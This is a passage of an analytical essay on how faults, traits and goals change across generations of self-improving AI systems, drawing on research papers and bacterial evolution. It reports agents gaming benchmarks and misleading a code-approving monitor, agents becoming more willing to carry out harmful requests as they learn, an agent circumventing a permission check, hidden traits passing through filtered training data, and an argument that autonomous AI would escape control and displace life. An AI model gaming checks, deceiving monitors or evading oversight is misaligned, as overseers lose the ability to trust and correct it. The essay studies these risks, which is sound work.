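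For all ten behaviours, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues then used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they no longer treated it as a clean test. They tested the chosen methods with a separate audit, in which one AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison. When agents searched on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others, as we would expect from the argument about selection.

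A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents copied a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to mislead the monitor that approved their code. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, by a lucky resubmission. The true rate could be higher, since the monitor and the agents ran on the same underlying model and may share blind spots. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

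The agents' best methods beat the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven behaviours for which people had proposed ideas. But each researcher had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a typical random error of 2 points, the top score would be about 5 points too high.

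Chen and colleagues also tried a case closer to a system improving its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours searching for training data to correct an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The corrected model scored 65% on the behavioural audit, against 72% for the released model. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the search here was trying to raise the audit score itself, so the 65% is weaker evidence than the audit scores in the main experiment.

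This work is good evidence that people don't have to write every repair by hand. They were still involved in the checking, because they chose the ten behaviours and the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as an open problem, since an agent can't search for a repair without a score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry about research whose quality is hard to judge. The agents' results could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving developers confident in an unsafe system.

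### Control and creativity

Better tests help most when designers know what they want. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that open-ended search has an additional difficulty, which they explain by separating three kinds of goal:

- The ideal objective is what the experimenter really wants, which normally includes not causing harm.
- The explicit incentives are what the search actually rewards.
- The agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue, if they are able to learn and have aims of their own.

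Specification gaming comes from a gap between what the designer wants and the explicit incentives. If the aim is an accurate image classifier, the gap can be small, because the designer can reward accuracy directly. In an open-ended search, the explicit incentive is usually a guess about what conditions will lead to something valuable. Natural selection, for example, rewarded survival and reproduction, not intelligence directly.

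Even with a perfect score, the agent incentives could differ from the explicit incentives. Evolution favoured people who felt hunger and sexual desire, because these feelings once led reliably to eating enough and having children. In modern conditions, people overeat and use birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues see a benefit in this as well as a failure. They think much of what people value, such as art and justice, exists because humans pursue more than reproduction. An open-ended search might likewise produce something better or worse than its designers asked for.

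This creates a tension between creativity and control. Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies trying to develop a new technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and publish everything, including discoveries that make weapons easier to build. In the other, a central agency decides what everyone works on and what they may share, which prevents some harm but probably also prevents many discoveries. Designers of an open-ended search face a similar choice, because a rule strict enough to exclude every unwelcome surprise would also exclude many useful discoveries.

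The tension may be milder if designers need to forbid only a few things. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest testing this with a search that must find as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever trying one that makes the robot crash into a wall. This is difficult because a search normally learns what to avoid by trying it. A crash in a simulator does no damage, but the digital evolution cases show that simulators have flaws too.

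Biology offers evidence for both sides. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, so people can steer what evolution has produced. But when Australians released cane toads to control a pest, the toads did great ecological damage without solving the pest problem. Ecoffet and colleagues say the evidence doesn't settle whether designers can resolve the tension, and they make few firm recommendations.

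*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that constraints that work early may stop working as an open-ended system changes, so people have to keep updating them. Ofria and the GenProg researchers updated their checks successfully, but they could inspect a failed run, change the check and start again. That may not be possible once a system has acted outside the laboratory.

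## How faults pass from one version to the next

A fault that gets past one check does more damage if later versions inherit it. Some inherited faults are copying errors, which make a copy differ from its original. Others are design errors, where the new version is built as intended but the design is wrong. Unlike living things, which pass on many copying errors, software passes on almost none, so the faults that matter most in a self-modifying AI are design errors.

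### Copying errors

In 1971, the German chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurately a molecule must copy itself to survive among its own mutants. Suppose a sequence has *L* sites, and each site has a probability *u* of changing when the sequence is copied. The chance of a perfect copy is

(1 − *u*)^*L* ≈ *e*^(−*uL*).

Suppose also that the original reproduces *σ* times as fast as the mutants. It can hold its place only if its perfect copies outnumber what a mutant leaves in the same time, so *σe*^(−*uL*) must be greater than 1. This gives Eigen's error threshold:

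*L* < ln(*σ*)/*u*.

With *u* = 0.001 and *σ* = 10, the limit is about 2,300 sites. A sequence of 1,000 sites copies itself perfectly 37% of the time, so the original leaves 3.7 perfect copies for every copy a mutant leaves. At 3,000 sites, only 5% of copies are perfect and the figure falls to 0.5. The mutants then crowd out the original, even though it reproduces ten times as fast. (This simple version assumes that all mutants are equally bad and never mutate back.)

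A large AI model would be far too long for this kind of copying. Suppose its file has 8 trillion bits and copying changes one bit in a trillion. A copy would contain eight errors on average. With *σ* = 10, the threshold would be 2.3 trillion bits.

But Eigen's threshold is almost irrelevant to digital copies, because computers don't need selection to weed out bad ones. The sender can divide the file into 8 million blocks and calculate a checksum for each, a short number that depends on every bit in the block. The receiver repeats the calculation and asks for a new copy of any block whose checksum doesn't match. In this example, that means resending about eight blocks. With a 256-bit checksum, a randomly damaged block has about a 1 in 10^77 chance of matching.

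### Design errors

A checksum doesn't help when a new version is supposed to differ from the old one. If an agent rewrites its search tool, nobody has a correct copy of the new tool to compare it with. Developers have to rely on tests, proofs and monitors, which will miss some faults.

Suppose each upgrade has a 1% chance of adding a hidden fault. The chance that at least one of 100 upgrades adds a fault is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If nobody ever removes a fault, the expected number is 1 after 100 upgrades and 10 after 1,000.

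Now suppose that each round also removes 5% of the faults already there. If the expected number of faults is *N*, the next round changes it to 0.95*N* + 0.01. This number stops rising when removals balance additions, at 0.05*N* = 0.01, or *N* = 0.2. The system is very close to that level after 100 upgrades and remains there after a million. At that level, the chance that it contains a fault at any given moment is roughly 18%.

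The number of faults can level off even if new ones keep appearing. If each round adds *a* faults on average and removes a share *r* of those present, the average number settles at *a*/*r*. If *a* is 0.01, cutting the removal rate from 5% to 0.1% would raise that number from 0.2 to 10.

This calculation underestimates the number of faults if the checks can't detect some of them. Suppose the checks can't detect one new fault in ten. The detectable faults settle at 0.18 on average, but the undetectable ones keep accumulating. After 1,000 upgrades, the system contains one undetectable fault on average, so the checks can't find most of its remaining faults.

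Faults can also cause other faults. A mistake in the tool that an agent uses to edit itself may spoil many later edits. If each fault causes *b* new ones per round, the expected number settles at *a*/(*r* − *b*), as long as *b* is smaller than *r*. With *r* at 5% and *b* at 3%, it settles at 0.5. With *b* at 6%, it never settles and eventually grows by about 1% a round. Whether a self-modifying system stays under control therefore depends on whether faults are repaired faster than they spread, and on whether any single fault could do irreversible damage before someone repairs it.

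### Agents that learn the wrong lessons

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to safety when AI agents learn from their own work. They use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways. They studied changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows).

In the memory experiment, a coding agent worked through the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and wrote down strategies for later use. The researchers then put those strategies in its prompt and asked it to write harmful code. In the workflow experiment, a program spent 20 rounds improving the way an agent solved coding problems. The researchers also tried adding a short instruction to each changed system, such as one telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules.

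| | Before | After the changes | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: harmful requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The improved workflow, which seemed harmless, generated three answers and chose the best. The selection step tended to pick more detailed answers, and when the request was for malicious code, more detailed answers were often more dangerous.

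Safety declined at different speeds in different parts of the agent. As two small models trained themselves for 200 steps on coding tasks they had invented, their safety scores drifted downwards. Shao and colleagues say that this kind of decline occurs without any explicitly harmful training data. A simulated customer service agent behaved well for dozens of rounds and then suddenly got much worse at around round 60, so a developer who tested it at round 50 would have seen no warning. Its records showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

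The tool experiment comes closest to a fault passing from one version to the next. Each of its 25 cases had two tasks. In one case, the agent first had to unpack an ordinary archive, and could build a tool to do it. It then had to unpack an archive that might contain a path leading to protected system files. Across eight language models, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. That figure includes 34.5% in which the tool was vulnerable, so the fault had come from the earlier task, and 31% in which the tool was sound but the agent used it carelessly.

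These experiments show that an agent can become less safe as it gets better at its job, even when there is no attacker and nobody rewards harm. They don't show that this is unavoidable, because nothing in the learning process removed changes that made the systems less safe. The repair rate in the fault calculation was therefore close to zero. The added instructions recovered only about a quarter of the lost refusals, but a sentence in a prompt is a weak repair. Developers could also delete a bad memory. In a related test with 40 hand-written histories of past cases, leading models often chose actions that had earned good ratings but harmed the user or the business, and none of them did so when the memory was removed.

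### Traits that pass through data

Finding a fault in a model's weights is much harder than deleting a memory. Developers often train a new model on the output of an older one, a practice called distillation. They can filter that output first, but Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a trait can pass to the new model despite the filtering, an effect they called subliminal learning.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the experiment. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then train a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining replies and ask it to name its favourite animal. The student sometimes answers that it loves cats, though its training data contained neither the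 instruction nor any mention of animals.

Filtering the data for forbidden content can't stop this, because the data contains none. If the trait were a tendency to deceive instead of a fondness for cats, developers might pass it to a new model without knowing. They could still discover it by testing the new model, but only if they thought to test for that trait.

The effect is fragile, however. Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The trait passed on best when the addition was neither too small nor too large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. Before training, one model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, it named them in 50.4% of answers when the test used the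 same standard opening instruction as the training, but in only 12.9% when the researchers left that instruction out.

Researchers disagree about how far the effect reaches. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that it doesn't occur when teacher and student come from different original models, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) says that it works mainly when they share a starting point. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites transfer between different models when the teacher is asked about a broad range of subjects. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) finds that teacher and student don't need to share their initial weights, training text, size or architecture. Different methods may explain part of the disagreement, since some of the students in that work learned from the teacher's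 probabilities for each next word, which contain more information than a list of numbers.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) also proposes a method that may reveal such traits even when people don't know what to look for. One teacher produces sets of training data for several different tasks, and a separate copy of the same student is trained on each set. The copies' weights change in different ways because the tasks need different skills. A hidden trait should push all the copies in a similar direction, so the change they share is a clue to it. The method is evidence against the view that people can only check for faults they have already imagined, though it works only for traits that affect the weights consistently.

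Subliminal learning happens in a single step from teacher to student. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* distinguishes it from model collapse, in which performance declines over repeated rounds of training on generated data. A model can inherit a dangerous trait without performing worse, so watching for a drop in performance won't reliably reveal the trait.

### Following a fault through its descendants

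Suppose two coding agents each find a way around a permission check. One uses it once and keeps no record. The other saves it as a skill, gets a high score for finishing the task and uses it again. Developers later train a new model on that second agent's work. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* to explain why judging one action at a time isn't enough, since both agents did the same thing but only the second passed it on.

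They define evolutionary safety as the study of how safety properties are kept, weakened or restored as AI systems build on their own improvements. They list six forms that the risk can take:

| Form of risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Intent drift | A research agent comes to value publishable findings over repeating its experiments |
| Accumulating errors | An inaccurate summary becomes the basis for new skills |
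| Contaminated experience | An agent remembers a permission that nobody gave |
| Eroding safety | A model gains ability but refuses harmful requests less reliably |
| A drifting or biased evaluator | A score that ignores permissions keeps favouring agents that break them |
| Inheritance and spread | A hidden trait reaches a new model through training data |

The forms overlap, and one bad update can produce several of them. Gong and colleagues are careful about the evidence for each form. For example, earlier experiments showed that models may behave differently when they appear to be observed, but not that their aims drift over successive updates.

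They propose measuring safety at four levels. The first is the state of a single version. The next is an accepted update, which developers can assess by putting the old and new versions through the same tests:

change in risk = risk(new version) − risk(old version).

Both measurements need the same evaluator and the same conditions. Otherwise an agent that has learned to write easier tests for itself could appear to have become safer.

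A trajectory covers a series of updates and can show slow decline or a fault that returns after repair. Developers have to separate the failure rate from the number of failures. An agent that causes 2 accidents in 1,000 tasks, and later 10 in 10,000, has caused more accidents in the later period but half as many per task.

The last level is the lineage, which here includes skills and tools as well as models. Developers can draw it as a family tree and record how many descendants a fault reached, how many generations it lasted and how long it took to appear. Two descendants may share a fault because they inherited it or because both learned it from the same bad benchmark. To tell which, developers have to test the descendants separately or remove the suspected source and see what changes.

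This is a plan for gathering evidence and doesn't itself show how often faults spread. It would supply the numbers for the fault calculation, such as how many faults an average update adds and how long they last. It also assumes that somebody keeps the old versions, records where everything came from and can stop an update. A machine population running entirely without people would have to do all of this itself.

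### The argument that no controller can keep up

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that such a population could not do it. Their argument is the core of *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the theory that AGI would evolve to expand at the expense of living things. It concerns a fully autonomous AI, which would have to run its own mines, refineries, power stations and chip factories to keep itself going without people. No present system is close to that.

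*What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary by Will Petillo that Ellen helped to edit, divides the case into nine steps. The first six concern control:

1. Every system can sense, model and influence only part of its surroundings.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that it can't foresee.
3. Some of those effects include new parts that act to increase their own growth more than the AI intended.
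4. Selection favours those parts over parts that serve the AI's original goals.
5. Keeping the original goals in place needs more control than any system could possibly have.
6. Parts that serve their own growth therefore gradually replace the rest.

The last three steps are that machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions, that machines would win the competition, and that biological life would eventually die out.

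Suppose the AI tries several new coatings for the pumps in its data centres. One makes the pumps last twice as long but slowly poisons the groundwater. The AI has no sensor for the poison and detects only that these pumps rarely break, so it orders more of them. The poison can spread without the AI having any goal of spreading it, because the same coating keeps the machinery running.

Landry and Ellen explain the supposed imbalance by comparing feedback through a controller with feedback through selection. To correct an effect, a controller has to detect it, model it, simulate what will happen, compare the result with its goals and then act. Each step takes time and computing power and leaves something out. Selection needs none of these steps. Any physical effect that helps a part last or be rebuilt can make that part more common, whether or not the controller detects the effect.

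They also argue that adding intelligence doesn't solve the problem. A more intelligent machine has more parts that process information, and those parts can interact in many more ways. If a second controller were added to correct the first, it would also need something to correct it.

Petillo illustrates the limits of simulation with two physical systems. The atoms of a gas move chaotically, but their movements average out, so a simple law predicts the pressure. Three bodies orbiting one another are much harder to predict over long periods because small errors grow. If an error of one part in a million doubles at every step, after 20 steps it is as large as the thing being measured. Landry and Ellen think an AI acting on the whole world would face the second kind of problem.

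### Objections and replies

One objection is that engineers already keep complicated systems working by adding backups and leaving a margin for error. A commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* accepts that some errors are inevitable but sees no reason why they must compound, since a more intelligent system should be better at building protections.

Ellen agrees that backups correct damaged bits very reliably and work well in aircraft, where the software isn't constantly changing. He thinks they fail when the parts keep learning new functions, because designers built the safeguards for the old functions. Copying errors and design errors are different problems, and he is right that solving one doesn't solve the other. Another defender of the theory points to the Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight despite inspections and regulation, but that case shows only that controls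 sometimes fail. Inspectors found the cause and airlines checked other aircraft, so the fault didn't keep multiplying.

Ellen says the objection succeeds only if nothing selects for dangerous errors, or if the AI can find and correct them comprehensively and quickly enough. Requiring comprehensive correction may be too strict. In the fault calculation, the number of faults stays low as long as repair outpaces their spread. Correction has to be comprehensive only for faults that could cause a catastrophe the first time they appear.

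Another proposal is to keep the AI's goals in a core that never changes, with many copies to protect them, while everything outside the core could adapt. Landry and Ellen reply that the surroundings keep changing, so a core that can't change will fall behind. They also say that an AI with strict enough limits on its learning would arguably never become fully autonomous.

That reply shows a trade-off between control and flexibility, but not the point at which it becomes fatal. A system can learn new facts about the world while keeping the same goal, as a doctor can learn new treatments and still want patients to recover. But a fixed core does leave a gap, because an AI could preserve its goals perfectly and still not know that its pumps were poisoning the groundwater.

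Critics also ask how long all this would take, since a danger that is possible but would take longer than the remaining life of the Sun doesn't matter in practice. Ellen answers that it would take at most a few hundred years, because digital code spreads much faster than genes. In support, he extends the past growth in energy use and finds that waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in under 400 years. But this projection doesn't show how quickly harmful variants would escape control, and he acknowledges that calculating the actual rates is beyond him.

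If an AI upgrades itself daily and the number of its faults grows by 1% with each upgrade, that number doubles every 70 days. At a growth rate of one part in a million per upgrade, doubling takes about 1,900 years.

Another objection is that if selection for growth always defeats other goals, it is hard to see how any intelligent being could keep a lasting preference for anything except survival. As a counterexample, one critic notes that most Hindus in India have refused to eat cows for thousands of years, although eating them would often have been profitable. Ellen replies that a few thousand years is short in evolutionary terms, and that people and cows need much the same environment, whereas machines could survive in conditions that would kill both.

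The argument therefore depends heavily on speed. If 4,000 years is too short for selection to overcome a human custom, an AI could lose its goals within a few hundred years only if selection works much faster on machines. It might, since software can change in seconds. But the AI's repairs would be faster too, so the argument holds only if selection speeds up more than repair does.

Someone else pointed out that an AI that really cared about people could discover the same danger and shut itself down. Defenders replied that this assumes the AI starts with the right goals and still has them when it discovers the danger. That is a fair reply to anyone who relies on voluntary shutdown, but it doesn't help prove that the goals must change.

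### The missing step

Supporters and critics of the theory identify step 5 as the main point of disagreement. Petillo says proving it is "beyond the scope" of his summary. He aims only to show that the theory is plausible and doesn't say whether he thinks it is true. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, Ellen didn't give one. He answered that the reasoning uses unfamiliar terms, that people tend to dismiss it too quickly, and that presenting a formal version is pointless until they understand the premises.

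Unfamiliar reasoning can still be right, but readers can't check a proof they haven't seen. To establish step 5, Landry and Ellen would need to define the amounts of control needed and possible in the same units, then show that the amount needed is always larger. The limits in steps 1 and 2 show only that control is incomplete. A thermostat can't track individual air molecules, but it can keep a room at 20 degrees because only their average energy matters. Similarly, Rice's theorem rules out a perfect checker for all programs, but it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program.

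Landry and Ellen could answer that a thermostat's designer knows which quantity matters, while nobody can list in advance everything that matters to the survival of life. The pump example shows why this is a serious difficulty, but the difficulty only supports the weaker conclusion that a self-sufficient AI might miss something vital, not that every possible design must fail. Step 4 also needs more support, because it relies on the assumption that the parts of an AI would vary, persist and multiply in the way that selection requires.

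## Whether AI variants would grow apart

Suppose two companies install the same AI accounting agent on the same day, and each copy then upgrades itself. After a year the copies will differ, if only because they have stored different invoices in memory. But the two lineages diverge only if the difference between them keeps growing from version to version. How much divergence matters depends on which of their features are growing apart.

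### Weights, skills and goals

Two systems can have different weights and behave identically. If someone swaps two units in one layer of a neural network, together with all their connections, many of the weights change places but every answer stays the same. Two agents with identical weights can also behave differently. For example, they will treat customers differently if only one has a memory that refunds earn high ratings.

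Skills can also diverge, as when one accounting agent becomes good at tax law and another at payroll. This is no more alarming than human accountants specialising. Diverging goals are more worrying. One agent might still try to keep accurate books while the other now tries to produce books that auditors won't question. The warning about AI splitting into variants is mainly about goals, but most of the evidence is about other differences, because developers can compare code and test scores directly but have to infer goals from behaviour.

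Several things could make the two agents grow apart. One may happen to try a better search tool first and build its later upgrades around it. Their experience differs if one company sells food and the other sells insurance. Selection differs if one company keeps the upgrades that save money and the other keeps those that reduce errors. A company that wants specialists may also deliberately turn one agent into several.

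In machine learning, chance alone can produce variants in a single round of training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, described how one training procedure can produce models that score equally well on the usual test but behave differently in use, even when only the random numbers used in training differ. Whether the differences then grow depends on what happens in later rounds.

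### A simple model of two lineages

A toy model shows what matters. (It is only an illustration, and the numbers don't come from real systems.) Let distance stand for how differently two versions behave. Two lineages start at the same point, and each upgrade moves each of them 1 unit in a random direction. Some of these steps cancel out, so the typical distance between the lineages after *n* upgrades is

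√(2*n*),

which is 10 units after 50 upgrades and 100 after 5,000.

Suppose each upgrade also pulls both lineages 20% of the way back towards a shared standard, such as a test that both must pass. If the typical distance is *D*, its square after the next upgrade is 0.64*D*² + 2. The square stops growing at about 5.6, so the distance settles near 2.4. With a pull of only 1%, it settles near 10.

The pull keeps the lineages together only if both companies use the same standard. If their standards are 30 units apart, the lineages will settle about 30 units apart, and a stronger pull will get them there sooner. Copying keeps the lineages close. If one company replaces its agent with a copy of the other's after every tenth upgrade, the distance returns to zero each time and typically reaches only about 4.5 between copies.

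Larger steps also leave the lineages further apart. Harris (2026) expects in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* that advanced AIs may design descendants very unlike their parents in a single generation. In the toy model, steps of 10 units with a 20% pull would keep the lineages about 24 units apart. Even if both returned fully to the standard before every upgrade, the next upgrade would leave them about 14 units apart. To keep such systems alike, people would have to limit how much a single upgrade can change.

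Harris is describing future systems. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine's branching archive all keep the same language model, so they change much less at each step than the systems Harris describes. Harris's mathematical model also leaves out communication between AIs, so its lineages can't borrow from one another.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

Biologists have watched nearly identical populations evolve separately for decades. In 1988, the American biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that differed only in a harmless genetic marker, which divided them into two groups of six. In *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, Lenski (2017) explains that every day his laboratory moves 1% of each population into a fresh flask, where the bacteria grow for between six and seven generations until they run out of glucose. The populations share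 only their ancestry and their conditions, since they never mix and the bacteria can't pass genes to one another.

How far the populations have diverged depends on what the biologists compare:

| What they compare | What they found |
|---|---|
| Fitness in the usual flask | Up about 70% in a typical population after 50,000 generations, with typical pairs only a few percent apart |
| Genes that changed | More than half of the protein-changing mutations fell in just 2% of the genes, in lineages with ordinary mutation rates |
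| Exact mutations | Very rarely the same in any two populations |
| Mutation rate | Much higher in half of the populations |
| Fitness in other conditions | Considerable differences, including on other foods |

So the populations stayed most alike in the quality selection acted on, and varied more in conditions they had never faced. This resembles the problem D'Amour and colleagues described. Two AI lineages that keep getting the same score on a shared benchmark may still behave differently on tasks it leaves out.

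One large difference also emerged, in the use of citrate. The flasks contain it, but *E. coli* normally can't use it as food when oxygen is present. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, reported that one population had begun to do so after more than 30,000 generations. None of the other eleven has done so, according to *80,000 Generations*, a post on the Long-Term Evolution Experiment's website.

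Lenski points out that each population had tried billions of mutations, so the others had plenty of chances to evolve citrate use. The researchers had frozen samples, which let them restart the population from 16 points in its history and replay its evolution thousands of times. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018), a review of this and similar experiments, reports that citrate use evolved again only in replays that started from generation 20,000 or later. Some earlier mutation had made it possible. Its later usefulness for citrate can't be why that mutation spread, since selection acts only on a mutation's present effects.

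Timing also mattered. In the original bacteria, using citrate would have helped slightly, but mutations that improved growth on glucose helped much more, so bacteria with those mutations outcompeted any that could use citrate. The glucose mutations then made citrate use harmful, until later mutations made it slightly helpful again. By then, big improvements on glucose had become rare, so the first weak citrate users could survive long enough to improve. Their population eventually grew several times larger.

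Lineages can diverge even inside one flask. *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* (Turner, Blount and Lenski, 2015) describes a population in which some bacteria evolved the ability to use citrate. Those that couldn't use it lived alongside them for more than 10,000 generations before dying out. In another population, a lineage that is better at using glucose has coexisted for over 40,000 generations with one that is better at using acetate, a waste product. Neither replaces the other because their food sources partly differ. AI variants that do different jobs could coexist for the same reason.

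Divergence can also reverse. After the twelve populations of bacteria had spent 2,000 generations on glucose, biologists moved samples from each to another sugar, maltose. Their fitness on maltose varied greatly at first but was much more similar after 1,000 generations. However, Blount and colleagues conclude from a range of experiments that selection is less able to make populations alike again when they have been apart for longer or in more different environments. The toy model does not include this effect, because its pull is equally strong however far apart the lineages are. If the experimental pattern also holds for AI, a common standard would work best when developers introduce it early.

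### Family trees of AI models

AI developers already produce lineages of models, although people still make most of the choices. Developers take a published model, fine-tune it (train it further for some purpose), and publish the result, which others may fine-tune again. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. One model from IBM had 146 recorded descendants over five generations, and some families were nearly 40 generations deep.

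Researchers compared the labels that developers attach to their models, such as task, language and licence. As expected, related models were more alike than models picked at random. But models fine-tuned from the same parent were more like one another than like the parent.

Independent random changes would produce the opposite pattern. In the toy model, a parent and child are one step apart, while two children of the same parent are typically 1.4 units apart because each has taken its own step. Laufer and colleagues infer that fine-tuning tends to move the children in a similar direction. Suppose each child takes a shared step of 2 units and a separate random step of 1 unit at right angles to it. Each child is then about 2.2 units from the parent, but the children are still about 1.4 units from each other. A shared change can therefore take models far from their ancestor without moving them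 further from one another.

The models change in fairly clear shared directions. The original models tend to list many languages, while their descendants list only a few, usually including English. The task label changes in 23% of cases, and 95% of those changes fit a single ordering of tasks. Licences tend to become more permissive, sometimes in apparent breach of the original terms.

A parent model's description is also about twice as long as its child's on average, and about 30% of derived models have descriptions with wording that marks them as automatically generated. This makes faults harder to check for, because tracing a fault through a lineage depends on good records of where each version came from.

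These findings are about labels, and two models with the same label may behave very differently. Some of the similarity between child models may also come from software that fills in their labels automatically. The study is good evidence that AI lineages branch and specialise, but it doesn't measure whether their goals diverge.

### Different models, similar answers

Models from separate lineages can also give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 language models 100 requests that have many good answers, such as writing a motto or a product description. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. The average similarity for pairs of different models was between 0.71 and 0.82, where 1 is the highest possible score. For example, when DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's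 GPT-4o described a range of iPhone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues note that randomly paired answers have a similarity score between 0.1 and 0.2. But those answers are usually about different subjects, so they would look different however original the models were. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes a stricter comparison, using answers to the same request that express different ideas. Their median similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question.

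Some of the similarity remains after this correction. The pairs in the original work scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. However, time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and changing the prompt reliably produced more variety. Neither group collected answers from people, who might also often compare time to a river, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real.

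Jiang and colleagues say it is unclear why the models are alike, but suggest shared data and training on text written by other models as possible causes. Either would act like the common pull in the toy model, even between companies that never exchange code. But both papers measure similarity at only one point in time. To show convergence, researchers would have to find the same lineages becoming more alike over time. Similar metaphors are also very weak evidence about the models' goals.

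Mistakes are more relevant to safety. Shashwat Goel and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable. If that continues, better models may differ less in the mistakes they make, which is the difference that matters most for error checking.

### Copying and merging

Separate species mostly can't exchange genes, so a useful change in one doesn't help the others. Software has no such barrier. If Lenski's populations had been programs, their owners could have copied the code for using citrate into the other eleven on the day it appeared. They could also have replaced eleven populations with copies of the best one, as a company does when it moves every customer to a new version.

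Copying a part doesn't always work, however. Bacteria need other mutations before they can grow well on citrate, and an agent may similarly need other tools or a different language model before a borrowed tool helps. Developers can also merge two models by combining their weights. This usually requires models with the same internal layout and works best if they come from the same original model. Like selection in the bacterial experiments, merging becomes less useful once lineages have grown far apart.

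Laufer and colleagues found that merging was much rarer on Hugging Face than other ways of deriving a model. They suggest that if merging becomes more popular, nearly all the models on the site could end up in one family.

Merging variants would slow their divergence, but it would also give faults more ways to spread. Gong and colleagues list merging among the ways unsafe behaviour may pass from one model to another. They also note that problematic habits can spread between AI agents through interaction alone, without anyone copying weights. An isolated lineage is better protected from other lineages' faults, but it also doesn't receive their fixes.

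AI variants are most likely to grow apart if their owners keep them isolated, reward them for different things and rarely replace them with a common version. A secret military system might meet all three conditions, but commercial models that learn from much the same text and compete on the same benchmarks do not.

### Whether variety helps error checking

The more variants differ, the more testing they need. If 100 variants differ so much that results from one don't apply to the others, each needs its own 3 million clean trials to show a failure rate below one in a million, for a total of 300 million. Identical copies need only one set of tests, but if those tests miss a fault, the same input will trigger it in every copy.

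Variants can also check one another. Suppose two accounting agents each get 1 invoice in 100 wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on about 1 invoice in 10,000, so comparing their answers will expose 99% of each agent's mistakes. But if both give the same wrong answer on 40% of the invoices that each gets wrong, the comparison will miss that 40%.

Engineers had hoped to make ordinary software more reliable in this way, by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking the majority result. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently, and found that their 27 programs failed together too often for that to be true. Students at two American universities had written the programs, which determined whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program was quite reliable by itself, but at least two failed together on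 1,255 of the million test inputs. The students had worked separately, but some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different people made mistakes in the same places.

A second version is still useful, since comparing the two in the accounting example exposes 60% of the mistakes. But AI variants with a common ancestor start with the same weights and training data, so they have much more in common at the outset than Knight and Leveson's students had. Jiang and colleagues also warn that a group of models may be less diverse than it appears.

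Models are more useful for checking each other when they make different mistakes. Two models can have different weights and writing styles and still fail on the same tasks. Developers can measure this overlap by giving both models questions with known answers and counting how often both get the same question wrong. They would have to repeat the measurement as the models change, and it can't cover questions that nobody knows how to answer.

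Comparing variants also doesn't reveal changes that all of them share. If every descendant of an agent has become equally willing to hide errors from auditors, none will stand out. Developers can detect this kind of drift by keeping the original agent unchanged and comparing it with its descendants on the same tasks.

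## Whether AI variants would evolve as organisms do

Versions of an AI agent form a Darwinian population only if inherited differences affect how many copies each version leaves, as Lewontin's conditions require. A company can keep 50 versions of an accounting agent for 50 clients without meeting these conditions. When they are met, selection changes the population, but the conditions don't specify which traits will spread.

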